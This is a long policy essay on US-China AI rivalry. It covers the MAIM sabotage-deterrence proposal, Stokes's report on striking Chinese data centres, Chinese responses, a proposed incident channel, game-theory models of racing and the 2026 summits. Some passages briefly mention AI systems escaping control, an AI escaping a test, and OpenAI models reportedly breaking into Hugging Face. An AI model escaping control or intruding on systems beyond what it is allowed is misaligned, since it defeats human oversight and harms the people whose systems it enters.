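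Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise that such a standoff could be unstable and suggest several ways to steady it. Governments would tell each other which AI activities they would not accept and how they might respond. They would put data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that answers customers' questions. Inspections might later replace some of the spying. Governments would also have to avoid protecting their AI projects so well that only a much larger attack could stop them. That would be hard to accept, because each country would be leaving some of its most valuable technology exposed to its main rival.

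They reject an American Manhattan Project for AGI for the same reason. Satellites would easily spot an enormous government computing centre, and Beijing would be unlikely to wait for the project to succeed. They think the plan wrongly assumes that rivals would accept permanent inferiority, or a risk of human extinction, without trying to prevent either. They still want the United States to stay competitive in AI, but not to openly seek a monopoly.

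### Stokes's proposal

In late August 2026 Jacob Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, published the report "Superpowers and AGI". Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, considered what the United States should do if a surprise breakthrough, perhaps in robotics, put China on course to reach AGI first.

He discussed the report at an online event on 3 September, and the South China Morning Post covered it the next day. He said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need before taking extreme measures. The options in his report ranged from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centres that trained and ran Chinese AGI, and a strike could come before China had built it.

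Stokes proposed preparing for an attack rather than launching one. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) presented the report as a call to begin preparing drills. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, from a French technology site, quotes Stokes's warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war. Stokes also suggested stealing China's AGI, though he admitted that American intelligence had for decades not organised itself to steal technological secrets.

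He went further than the Special Competitive Studies Project's memo for the incoming president, which called for options only against AGI that a rival had already turned against the United States. His proposal also differs from MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang intend to stop any country, including their own, from gaining a monopoly. American models are already months ahead of Chinese ones, so an American strike on China's leading project could create such a monopoly.

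Hendrycks and Khoja would also object to his trigger, since they write that a state threatening sabotage over "vacuous thresholds like 'AGI'" would not effectively shape a rival's expectations. The threshold is even vaguer in Chinese, because the usual term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. China's five-year plan openly calls for exploring routes to what this term describes, so Chinese officials could not be sure what they would have to avoid.

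### Direct reactions in China

Chinese media gave MAIM little coverage. Only six of the articles in Duff's study discussed the paper, perhaps because deterrence between China and the United States is a sensitive subject. One came from a state-backed think tank, but Duff didn't name it or describe its argument, so his study doesn't show whether anyone close to the Chinese state thought the scheme would work.

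Stokes got a quicker response, probably because he had talked about bombing China. In a headline on 4 September, Guancha called the idea "reckless in the extreme" (鲁莽至极), a phrase it took from William Hartung, an American arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, who warned of a war between two nuclear powers. China.com's military channel and 华侨网, a website for overseas Chinese, carried the story the same day.

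The writer also argued that AGI was a technological hypothesis that had not yet become real, and that Stokes had made it a reason to attack China's civilian infrastructure. The writer acknowledged that a think-tank report is not American government policy, but said that discussing such strikes in public poisoned the atmosphere and that competition in technology was no reason to declare war.

The next day Kankan News, a Shanghai outlet, ran a video in which Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai AI Research Institute responded to Stokes. The headline attributed the talk of attacking Chinese data centres to American anxiety.

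These reactions are weak evidence about official thinking, because any country's newspapers would condemn a proposal to bomb it, whatever their editors thought of AGI. Still, the article did not threaten retaliation or suggest that China might have reason to bomb American data centres, a point that someone who accepted the logic of MAIM could easily have made. The writer described AGI as a hypothesis, so the point may not have seemed worth making.

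### When a malfunction looks like an attack

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), has not answered MAIM directly, but two of her essays are relevant to it. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) describes the US-China contest over AI as a security dilemma. In Xiao's account, Washington restricts technology and builds alliances in the name of its own security, Beijing sees this as an attempt to contain China, and the mistrust makes it harder for the two governments to talk.

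As an example of this, her centre, CISS, has since noted that some people in Washington saw China's launch of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as a response to Pax Silica, the American-led technology alliance.

A Chinese official who had read about Stokes's proposal to prepare sabotage against a rival's AI would sensibly want to protect China's data centres. But that precaution could make an attack more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state hardened its AI project after its rivals had issued demands and warnings, those rivals would have ample confirmation of its "belligerent intentions".

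Like the proponents of MAIM, Xiao wants the two governments to agree on red lines. In MAIM, these mark what might provoke sabotage, whereas Xiao's mark sensitive areas in which the countries cannot cooperate, so that they can work together elsewhere. She warns both sides against constantly enlarging those areas and wants official channels to stay open during a crisis.

In June 2026, in the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, she warned more specifically that as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, governments may struggle to distinguish a technical malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack. She wrote that this uncertainty could itself be destabilising in a crisis.

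Covert sabotage would make that problem much worse, because it works best when it looks like an ordinary fault. Large AI projects already have hardware failures and software bugs. If Chinese engineers knew that Washington had plans to damage their work secretly, they would have to consider sabotage whenever something important broke. American engineers would have the same worry about China.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require anyone to know who carried out an attack, since the risk of losing a project can deter a state either way. That may be true, but their argument leaves out how a state might respond to a suspected attack. A government that wrongly blamed its rival for an accident might retaliate, and the rival would see this as an unprovoked attack.

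Dong Ting, Xiao's colleague at CISS, explains in the same collection why such mistakes are likely. When trust is low, she writes, people assume the worst about anything unclear. She was discussing fake videos, but the same is true of broken computers. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Khrushchev's messages to Kennedy took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline the following year. Dong says the hotline settled no fundamental dispute but gave leaders a few hours' breathing room in later crises.

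On 3 September, the day Stokes spoke, CISS posted a Chinese translation of Xiao's article for *Foreign Policy*. In it, Xiao hoped that the coming government talks on AI would build technical confidence and prevent competition from causing a crisis. She noted that accidents involving frontier models were increasing, yet the two governments had held no formal dialogue on AI since May 2024.

### Qi Haotian's incident channel

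Qi Haotian of Peking University has made the most practical Chinese proposal. Writing in the same collection about military AI, he suggested that China and the United States set up a channel with a deliberately narrow job. It would not try to solve a crisis or settle who was to blame. Officials would use it to check "whether a dangerous AI-related anomaly is real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". (A spoofed anomaly is one that somebody has faked.)

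Qi wanted a short template so that officials could exchange the essential facts quickly. The fields in this table are his, but the incident is invented.

| Field | Example of what China might report |
|---|---|
| Time window | Began at 02:10 and had not ended by 02:50 |
| Affected sector | Electricity supply in one province |
| Preliminary confidence in attribution | Low |
| Indicators of potential spoofing | Commands seem to come from an American company, but somebody may have forged the records |
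| Steps taken to contain spread | Operators have disconnected the AI system that issues the commands |

A message like this would let Washington check whether an American company's AI had escaped from a test, and tell Beijing before Chinese officials decided they were under attack. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July could have broken into a Chinese company instead. The channel would also help if criminals or a third country tried to make one government blame the other.

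It would be much less useful if one of the two governments had caused the damage. That government could deny it. The other would probably say little about an attack on its most secret AI project, because it would be telling its attacker how much it had noticed. Qi accepts that recognising common risks is not enough to stop suspicion from reinforcing itself.

A policy of covert sabotage would also undermine communication about real accidents. If Chinese officials knew that American policy was to disguise sabotage as accidental failure, they would have little reason to believe an American assurance that a failure was accidental. To some extent, a government therefore has to choose between keeping the option of covert sabotage and being believed when it denies responsibility. The direct channel for serious incidents that Bessent announced in November would face the same problem.

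### Would Beijing feel threatened enough?

MAIM's supporters expect Chinese leaders to see the danger in American superintelligence. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article promoting MAIM, predicted that Xi would not "stand idly by" if an American monopoly on power were imminent. This prediction depends on Xi believing that such a monopoly is imminent.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has broken the theory into parts that are easier to test. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumes that the United States is ahead and that China is considering sabotage. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) MAIM then depends on three claims:

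1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. Delaney thinks this is about 70% likely.
2. If so, China will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months. He gives this about 60%.
3. If that happens too, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He also gives this about 60%.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM correctly describes what will happen. Delaney thinks that whether governments should want this outcome depends on how people weigh the risk of nuclear war against the risk of losing control of AI.

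Delaney uses "losing nearly all its power" to mean that the Communist Party would fall or China would no longer be a great power. He thinks Beijing might expect this because Chinese intelligence watches American AI companies closely and an intelligence explosion would probably take long enough for China to notice. He also argues that an American AI that escaped control would be as bad for China as one that obeyed Washington, so Beijing could feel threatened even if it doubted that America could control its AI. The warning in *Qiushi* about human survival fits the scenario in which AI escapes control.

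Delaney observes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports on official thinking, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They expect a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as how capable it is. Even Huang Ping, who called the race a knockout game, feared that losing would mean lost markets and slower growth, with the Party still in power. A government might subsidise its companies heavily to avoid that outcome, but it seems very unlikely to attack American data centres.

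Hendrycks and Khoja reply that people should assume Chinese security analysts are as alert to these dangers as American ones. That may be right, since China's intelligence officers do not publish their best assessments. But Li Yan, of the state security ministry's think tank, was alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos and still did not propose stopping the Americans.

Delaney's 70% figure therefore looks high on the public evidence. If it were 30%, for example, the chance that all three claims are true would fall from 25% to about 11%. The other two figures would not change, because they are already conditional on Beijing being convinced.

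The second claim is also hard to square with Chinese officials' regular statements that no country can monopolise AI and that American barriers will fail. Delaney points out that if officials believe this, they expect to catch up and have no need for sabotage. Even if they don't believe it, saying it makes any threat less credible, because Washington has less reason to think that China would risk war to prevent a monopoly.

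Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. Russian pilots do not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but they behave more cautiously because one might. Russian officials, however, know that NATO countries care about their airspace. American officials would have to believe that China cared enough about superintelligence to attack over it, and Chinese officials have given few public signs that it does.

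China's ability to carry out the threat is also uncertain. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Delaney considers computing power centralised and relatively easy to sabotage. They may both be right, since delaying one company's project is much easier than stopping a whole country's AI development. A six-month delay would satisfy Delaney's second claim, but it would protect China only if Chinese companies used the time to catch up or the two governments used it to reach an agreement.

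An agreement would require China to slow down too. Delaney expects that if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, it would provoke the United States rather than make it back down. Beijing is spreading AI through the economy as fast as it can, and several Chinese companies are trying to make their models improve themselves. Washington would therefore find it hard to believe that China was sabotaging American AI only to make everyone stop.

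Doubts about the importance of AGI make Chinese leaders less likely to attack a rival's project first, but give them no reason to tolerate an American attack on their own. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotaging a bid for total power is self-defence, and that international norms will change to accept it. This argument could persuade Chinese leaders only if they thought their own project might give China such power. Otherwise they would see the sabotage as plain aggression against data centres that served Chinese factories, hospitals and some of the country's 700 million users of generative AI, and they might well take it as the start of a general war.

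### What either side could see

A government would also need to know when to act. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that this would be very hard. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm leaves nothing similar to count. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials even though the company was quite open about its work.

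Arnold worries that Washington could overestimate or underestimate China's progress. Washington might see China collecting advanced chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that China was close to superintelligence. AI Plus makes this mistake more likely because serving a whole economy takes many chips. Washington might also miss a new design that needed few chips. If each side thought the other might strike on suspicion, both would have a reason to strike earlier.

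Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms when real attempts to dash for superintelligence are rare. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that American analysts examine 200 suspicious Chinese projects, of which ten are real attempts. If the analysts recognise nine of the ten but wrongly raise the alarm over one in ten of the rest, they will have nine correct alarms and 19 false ones. A president who ordered sabotage after every alarm would be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

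Arnold adds that Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate than American companies, which have weak security and work in an open society. China's open models partly make up for this, because Americans can download and study them. Spying on a rival's progress is also difficult to distinguish from stealing its methods, so the monitoring that MAIM requires could speed up the race.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of war. They reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem, and that governments would do better to discuss their limits beforehand than to improvise in a panic. They propose fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to AI that helps human researchers, as a clearer red line than AGI. They expect superintelligence to follow months or years later, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that not every limit has to be exact.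 For example, American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be.

Dropping MAIM would not make the race safe. But under a formal policy of sabotage, officials would have plans ready and be expected to use them, which could make a doubtful alarm more dangerous. The comparison with cyberattacks also makes detection look easier than it is. A government can tell when its power grid has failed, but it cannot easily tell how much of a foreign company's research people still do. If the people supervising Zhipu's work on self-improvement gradually stepped back, the company would cross the line without building anything visible to satellites.

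Inspections could help, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope that fear of sabotage would push governments to accept them. But Sun Chenghao, another CISS researcher, writes in the Tsinghua collection that nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much mutual transparency soon, and that a lack of trust makes verification even harder. If the two governments came to see superintelligence as decisive, they would presumably treat it as one of those capabilities.

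Mazarr's alternative is closer to what Xiao and Qi want. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI. He also proposes that both countries improve their intelligence gathering and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. He wants the United States to disperse, conceal and protect its AI infrastructure so that nobody could gain by striking first. Supporters of MAIM would find this protection alarming because a country could also use it to hide a rush to build superintelligence. Mazarr thinks the danger is small because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and at different times in different fields, but he accepts that a single clear threshold could completely change the situation.

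## What the Chinese answers do to the race

Both the threats behind MAIM and Mazarr's promise not to attack would work only if each government judged correctly what the other believed about AGI. A government that expects the first country to dominate has a much stronger reason to race than one that expects an ordinary advantage. Either will also act on what it thinks its rival believes. Some simple games with illustrative numbers show what Chinese doubt about the American argument can change.

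### When both governments expect the winner to dominate

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back. Dominating the other is worth 100, being dominated is worth −100, and racing subtracts 10 from a country's result. A country that races alone dominates the other. If both race, each has an even chance of dominating, so the possible gain and loss cancel out and each expects −10. If both hold back, neither dominates. Each cell lists the American result first.

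| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 0, 0 | −100, 90 |
| **United States races** | 90, −100 | −10, −10 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China holds back, racing gives the United States a payoff of 90 instead of 0. If China races, racing cuts the American loss from 100 to 10. China faces the same choice, so both race and end up at −10, although both would have got 0 by holding back.

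Matt Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma with China is real but that he doubts superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage. He said Bessent fears that a China with superintelligence could wreck America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the country permanently subservient. Sheehan said that people who work on nuclear security find this very hard to believe.

The two parts of Sheehan's view are compatible, because a much smaller prize can also create a prisoner's dilemma. If leading were worth 20 and trailing meant losing 20, both countries would still race, because each would gain a net 10 by racing alone and would lose 10 rather than 20 by racing against a rival.

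The size of the prize matters more for what happens after the race. Governments that compete for markets or a modest military edge will face each other again, so each can reward restraint and punish cheating. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who spent decades working with China and is now at the Asia Society, uses this point against Washington in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He recommends cooperating first and then copying the rival's last move. But if the winner gains permanent dominance, the loser can never punish cheating, so Graylin's advice will reassure only people who already doubt that the winner would dominate.

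### When only one government expects it

Suppose the American government still expects the winner to dominate, while the Chinese government thinks being first brings nothing lasting. For China, racing is then just an expense. The table shows each government's expectations, which may be wrong.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 0, 0 | −100, −10 |
| **United States races** | 90, 0 | −10, −10 |

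China holds back, but the United States still races, because racing improves its expected result by 90 whatever China does. The United States has wasted 10 if China is right about AGI, but if China is wrong, holding back has let the United States dominate it.

Chinese doubt would do more to prevent a race if Americans feared being dominated but did not want to dominate anyone. Suppose that winning is worth nothing to the United States and losing still leaves it 100 worse off. If China holds back, racing leaves the United States 10 worse off for no benefit, so it holds back too. If China races, the United States is 100 worse off if it holds back, but 60 worse off on average if it races (a half chance of losing 100, plus the 10 from racing itself). The United States would then want to do whatever China did, and good evidence that China was not racing would be enough to stop the United States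 from racing.

This is close to what game theorists call a stag hunt. Two hunters do best if they catch a stag together, but each will chase hares if he expects the other to desert him. Graylin also prefers this model, though in his version the United States hunts the stag, superintelligence, alone while China collects hares by spreading practical AI. His version doesn't quite fit the model, because a country can build superintelligence without its rival's help. Restraint is more like the stag, since neither country can achieve it alone.

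Americans have expressed both fear and ambition as motives for racing. Bessent said in September that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, while the Special Competitive Studies Project wrote of "dominance for the next century". China could ease the fear by showing that it was not racing, but this would make dominance look easier to achieve.

### How much doubt is enough?

Few governments would be certain whether the winner would dominate. In the first game, racing improves a country's result by 100 before costs if the winner would dominate. A government that gives this a probability *p* therefore expects racing to be worth 100 × *p*, minus the cost of 10, so it should race if *p* is above 10%.

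Chinese leaders' doubts about the American argument restrain the race only if those doubts are strong. A leader who gave the argument a 5% chance of being right would hold back, but one who gave it a 30% chance would still expect to gain 20 by racing, despite thinking the argument probably wrong.

The threshold changes with the circumstances.

| Illustrative case | Benefit of racing if the winner would dominate | Cost of racing | Race if *p* is above |
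|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| The rival is already racing, and joining in gives only a one-in-ten chance of winning | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Racing adds 12 percentage points to the risk of a disaster as bad as being dominated | 100 | 22 | 22% |
| The same, but the disaster is five times as bad | 100 | 70 | 70% |

The second case, in which a country holds back because racing gives it little chance of winning, is the most relevant to a country with few chips. If this were China's reason, it would look the same from outside as a country that doubted the first to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage. More chips might then be enough to make China race, even if its leaders' beliefs about that advantage stayed the same.

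The last two cases show why warnings about loss of control could restrain a government more than doubts about dominance. A leader who thought dominance quite likely might still hold back for fear of a much worse disaster. But this assumes that holding back removes the extra danger, and it may not if the rival carries on.

Graylin gives another reason for a low *p*. Approving an AI model for the American military's classified work can take more than a year. He cites reports that planners of recent American operations against Iran used a model that was 20 months old. A lead of a few months could disappear before the winner's armed forces could use it. They could skip the checks in an emergency, but they would be trusting untested AI in a war with a nuclear power.

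### Could an American project wake Beijing up?

If China is holding back because it doubts that the first country to build AGI gains a decisive advantage, the United States has reason not to convince it otherwise. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made this argument in late 2024 after a two-week trip to China. He had asked people there what might make the country take AGI much more seriously. Most said they did not know, but one suggestion was that a high-profile AI project led by the American state would do it fastest, especially if its stated aim was American dominance.

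Todd concluded that calls for a Manhattan Project could easily defeat their own purpose. He thought Americans who wanted to stay ahead would do better to keep quiet and hope nothing changed. If they went ahead anyway, he thought they would need much stricter export controls.

The games show how much damage such a mistake might do. Suppose an American announcement raised Beijing's estimate of *p* from 5% to 15%. In the basic case China would start racing, and the expected American result would fall from 90 to −10. The United States would do better with an unannounced project, if it could keep the project quiet.

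There is little evidence for the effect itself. Todd was passing on one suggestion from private conversations in which most people had no answer. China's five-year plan, which calls for exploring routes to AGI, came after Stargate and the Genesis Mission, but its drafters had plenty of other reasons to write about AI. None of the American programmes was a state project to build AGI, so the provocation that Todd's contact had in mind has not yet happened.

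Secrecy would also help only for a while. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern argues that a successful AGI would itself prompt China to start racing. Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked what they would do next once it was clear that Germany and Japan had no serious rival projects. Their effort to beat Hitler to the bomb ended up giving the Soviet Union an urgent reason to build one.

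### The May summit and China's counter-offer

Talks could restrain the race by changing what each government believes about the other. The US and China held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and Biden agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the two countries held no second AI dialogue for more than two years after the Geneva meeting.

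Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 revived the idea. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the two leaders with a more pragmatic approach to AI. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to set up shared guardrails for the most advanced models. But The Next Web took Trump's remarks on the flight home as a sign that the subject was on the agenda, not as a policy.

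The leaders agreed to improve communication about AI risks. They also created a trade board for "non-sensitive goods", but the Council on Foreign Relations thinks this leaves AI, advanced chips and export controls for other negotiations. Chips probably affect the speed of the race more than anything else the two governments could bargain over.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Chinese Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil among the members. No major Western democracy joined. WAICO is based in Shanghai and is meant to help poorer countries with training, computing power and data. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years. If they all went to the 28 other founding members, each would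 get about 36 a year.

Writing in China Daily, Xiao Qian presented WAICO as part of an alternative to the race. She contrasted a world in which countries treat AI as a strategic asset and restrict access to it with one in which they share it as a public good. Many governments may find the second attractive. At a UN meeting on AI in Geneva that month, most of the non-government groups that submitted comments put safety first, while governments gave priority to building their own AI capabilities.

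Graylin thinks that China intends WAICO to compete with Western institutions, but that most of its planned work would fit well with the UN's goals. He therefore advises Western countries to take part as observers instead of boycotting it. However, WAICO is a limited answer to the American argument. It could make a commercial monopoly harder by giving more countries access to Chinese AI, but training engineers in Indonesia would do little to restrain a government that expected superintelligence to bring it military dominance.

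### The September dispute over slowing down

In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. He also asked for tighter chip controls on China and action against Chinese distillation. He told CBS News that the hardest problem with his proposal was what to do if China did not slow down too. The administration and its allies in Congress rejected a pause, and Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves.

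Global Times asked Chinese experts about the dispute in an article that Sputnik also published as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). The experts thought both American positions were forms of containment. Technology analyst Ma Jihua said officials wanted to keep American dominance, while companies talked about slowing down to stop competitors from catching up. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the safety warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

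The charge of containment is partly fair, because Amodei's plan was designed to preserve the American lead. A Chinese government that expected the winner to dominate would have no reason to welcome the plan, since China would still lose the race, only more slowly. The plan might nevertheless be sensible for Americans, and the dangers Amodei described could be real even if the plan is bad for China.

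Ma also predicted that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." This describes a prisoner's dilemma, and it applies to Chinese companies as well. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under China's Commerce Ministry, said that Americans always assume others would treat them the way Americans would treat others. If so, Chinese reassurances will do little to persuade Washington. But none of the three experts said that China would slow down if American companies did, and that offer would have been harder for Americans to dismiss.

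### Two sets of records

The two governments discussed AI again during trade talks just before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Xinhua called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reported a plan for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security.

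After the summit on 24 September, the White House announced that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and had agreed to set up a channel for incidents. The announcement, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), also promised a further exchange by November. In China's more modest account, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue on AI and work together to prevent its misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

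The two governments' records differ even on what to call the technology. The White House said that Xi and Trump had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording. More practically, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough for the new channel, or what each side would have to report.

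In a speech shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two governments would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

Xi and Trump met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails", while BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum guardrails". Trump said he and Xi had talked about superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed how to define it. The agreement is therefore poor evidence that either leader expects AI to become far better than people at nearly everything.

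Bessent made the most specific claim the next day. He told CNBC that both leaders wanted people involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major" military operation should begin without a person (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Neither government has explained how the rule will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

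The public record on the Chinese side consists mainly of Xi's call for joint work on AI's dangers. At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two may have agreed on more in private.

The talks so far have dealt with accidents and misunderstandings and have not addressed the race itself. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Xi and Trump are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

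### Is Beijing sincere?

A country that is behind gains if the leader relaxes. A Chinese government that secretly expected the winner to dominate would therefore have good reason to deny that there was a race, and one that really doubted the winner would dominate would say the same. Only actions that a believer would have more reason to avoid than a doubter can help to tell them apart. Beijing might also be sincere in doubting that the winner would dominate but insincere in its warnings about loss of control, or the other way round.

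A government that believed the claim would presumably pay for a few enormous training projects. Recorded Future, a security company, judged in early 2025 that Chinese government funding for AI probably exceeded that of American federal and state governments. But that money supports far more than AGI research, and Graylin describes China's total build-out of AI infrastructure as a fraction of America's. This spending looks like that of a government that doubts the claim, though one that believed it but could not get enough chips might spend in much the same way.

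DeepSeek, which is now partly state-owned, could become a better test. It has no conventional business model, and Graylin found that people expect the state to support it in the long run. If Beijing paid for ever larger training runs with little hope of profit, that would suggest that leaders saw more at stake than sales, though national prestige could also explain it.

Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200 chip suggests that it doesn't believe a few months' lead in AI would decide everything, since a government that believed this should have bought as many H200s as it could. The H200 is the best chip that American companies may sell to China under licence, and Chinese practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Yet Beijing has required companies to get its approval before buying H200s. In the spring the American commerce secretary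 suggested that none had been sold, and in November Bessent was still seeing few orders.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing doubts the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The observer also thinks a government that doubts this claim would have a 60% chance of restricting H200 purchases, and one that believes it a 20% chance. The restrictions should then raise the observer's confidence that Beijing doubts the claim to 75%.

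However, Graylin reports that Chinese companies still train their best models largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, through partners abroad. Refusing H200s at home therefore did them less harm than it seemed to, and even a believer might have refused the chips to help Chinese chipmakers. If that raises the chance of a believer refusing them from 20% to 40%, the observer's confidence should be only 60%.

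The American restrictions of November may soon make this evidence much clearer. If they cut off the rented chips and Beijing still discourages H200 purchases, it will be giving up computing power that its companies badly need. If Beijing instead approves large orders, its earlier restraint will look more like confidence in the foreign supply than doubt about the race.

If Beijing seriously feared losing control of AI, it could restrict research on self-improving AI, even if that hurt Chinese companies. It has not publicly done so, despite the warning in *Qiushi*. People close to Chinese regulators told Graylin that "safety" mainly meant security and control of information. He found that laboratories treated safety as obeying the rules and mostly did not prioritize preventing loss of control. Those conversations took place in July, before the *Qiushi* article, so priorities may have begun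 to change since then.

Several people at the laboratories argued that American chip controls make AI less safe, because a laboratory without enough computing power will do less testing. That is plausible, but laboratories that want more chips have a reason to argue this whether or not it is true. The argument would be more convincing if they promised to use a fixed share of any additional chips for safety testing.

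In July, Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models, though laboratory leaders told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to stop releasing theirs. Chinese AI companies increasingly depend on foreign customers, so restrictions would be expensive. If Beijing imposed them anyway, it would suggest that China's leaders saw the models as strategic assets, and their talk of AI as a public good would be much harder to believe.

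**Verification.** At the Shanghai conference in July, several Chinese participants told Graylin without prompting that they would support an international standard for testing AI safety, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Others discussed a shared vocabulary for AI incidents, a common reporting form and tests that both countries would recognise. They cited the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which helped the American and Soviet navies avoid dangerous encounters while they remained rivals.

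These ideas would be useful whatever Beijing's motives, and Graylin argues that Washington should judge them by whether they improve on the present situation. But they are weak evidence of sincerity, because China would give up little by adopting them. Letting foreign experts test an unreleased Chinese model, or check how a large data centre used its chips, would be stronger evidence because it would expose valuable secrets. Beijing would want the same access in America, and Graylin's Chinese contacts doubted that the United States would keep any agreement. Neither government has publicly offered such access to its most advanced projects.
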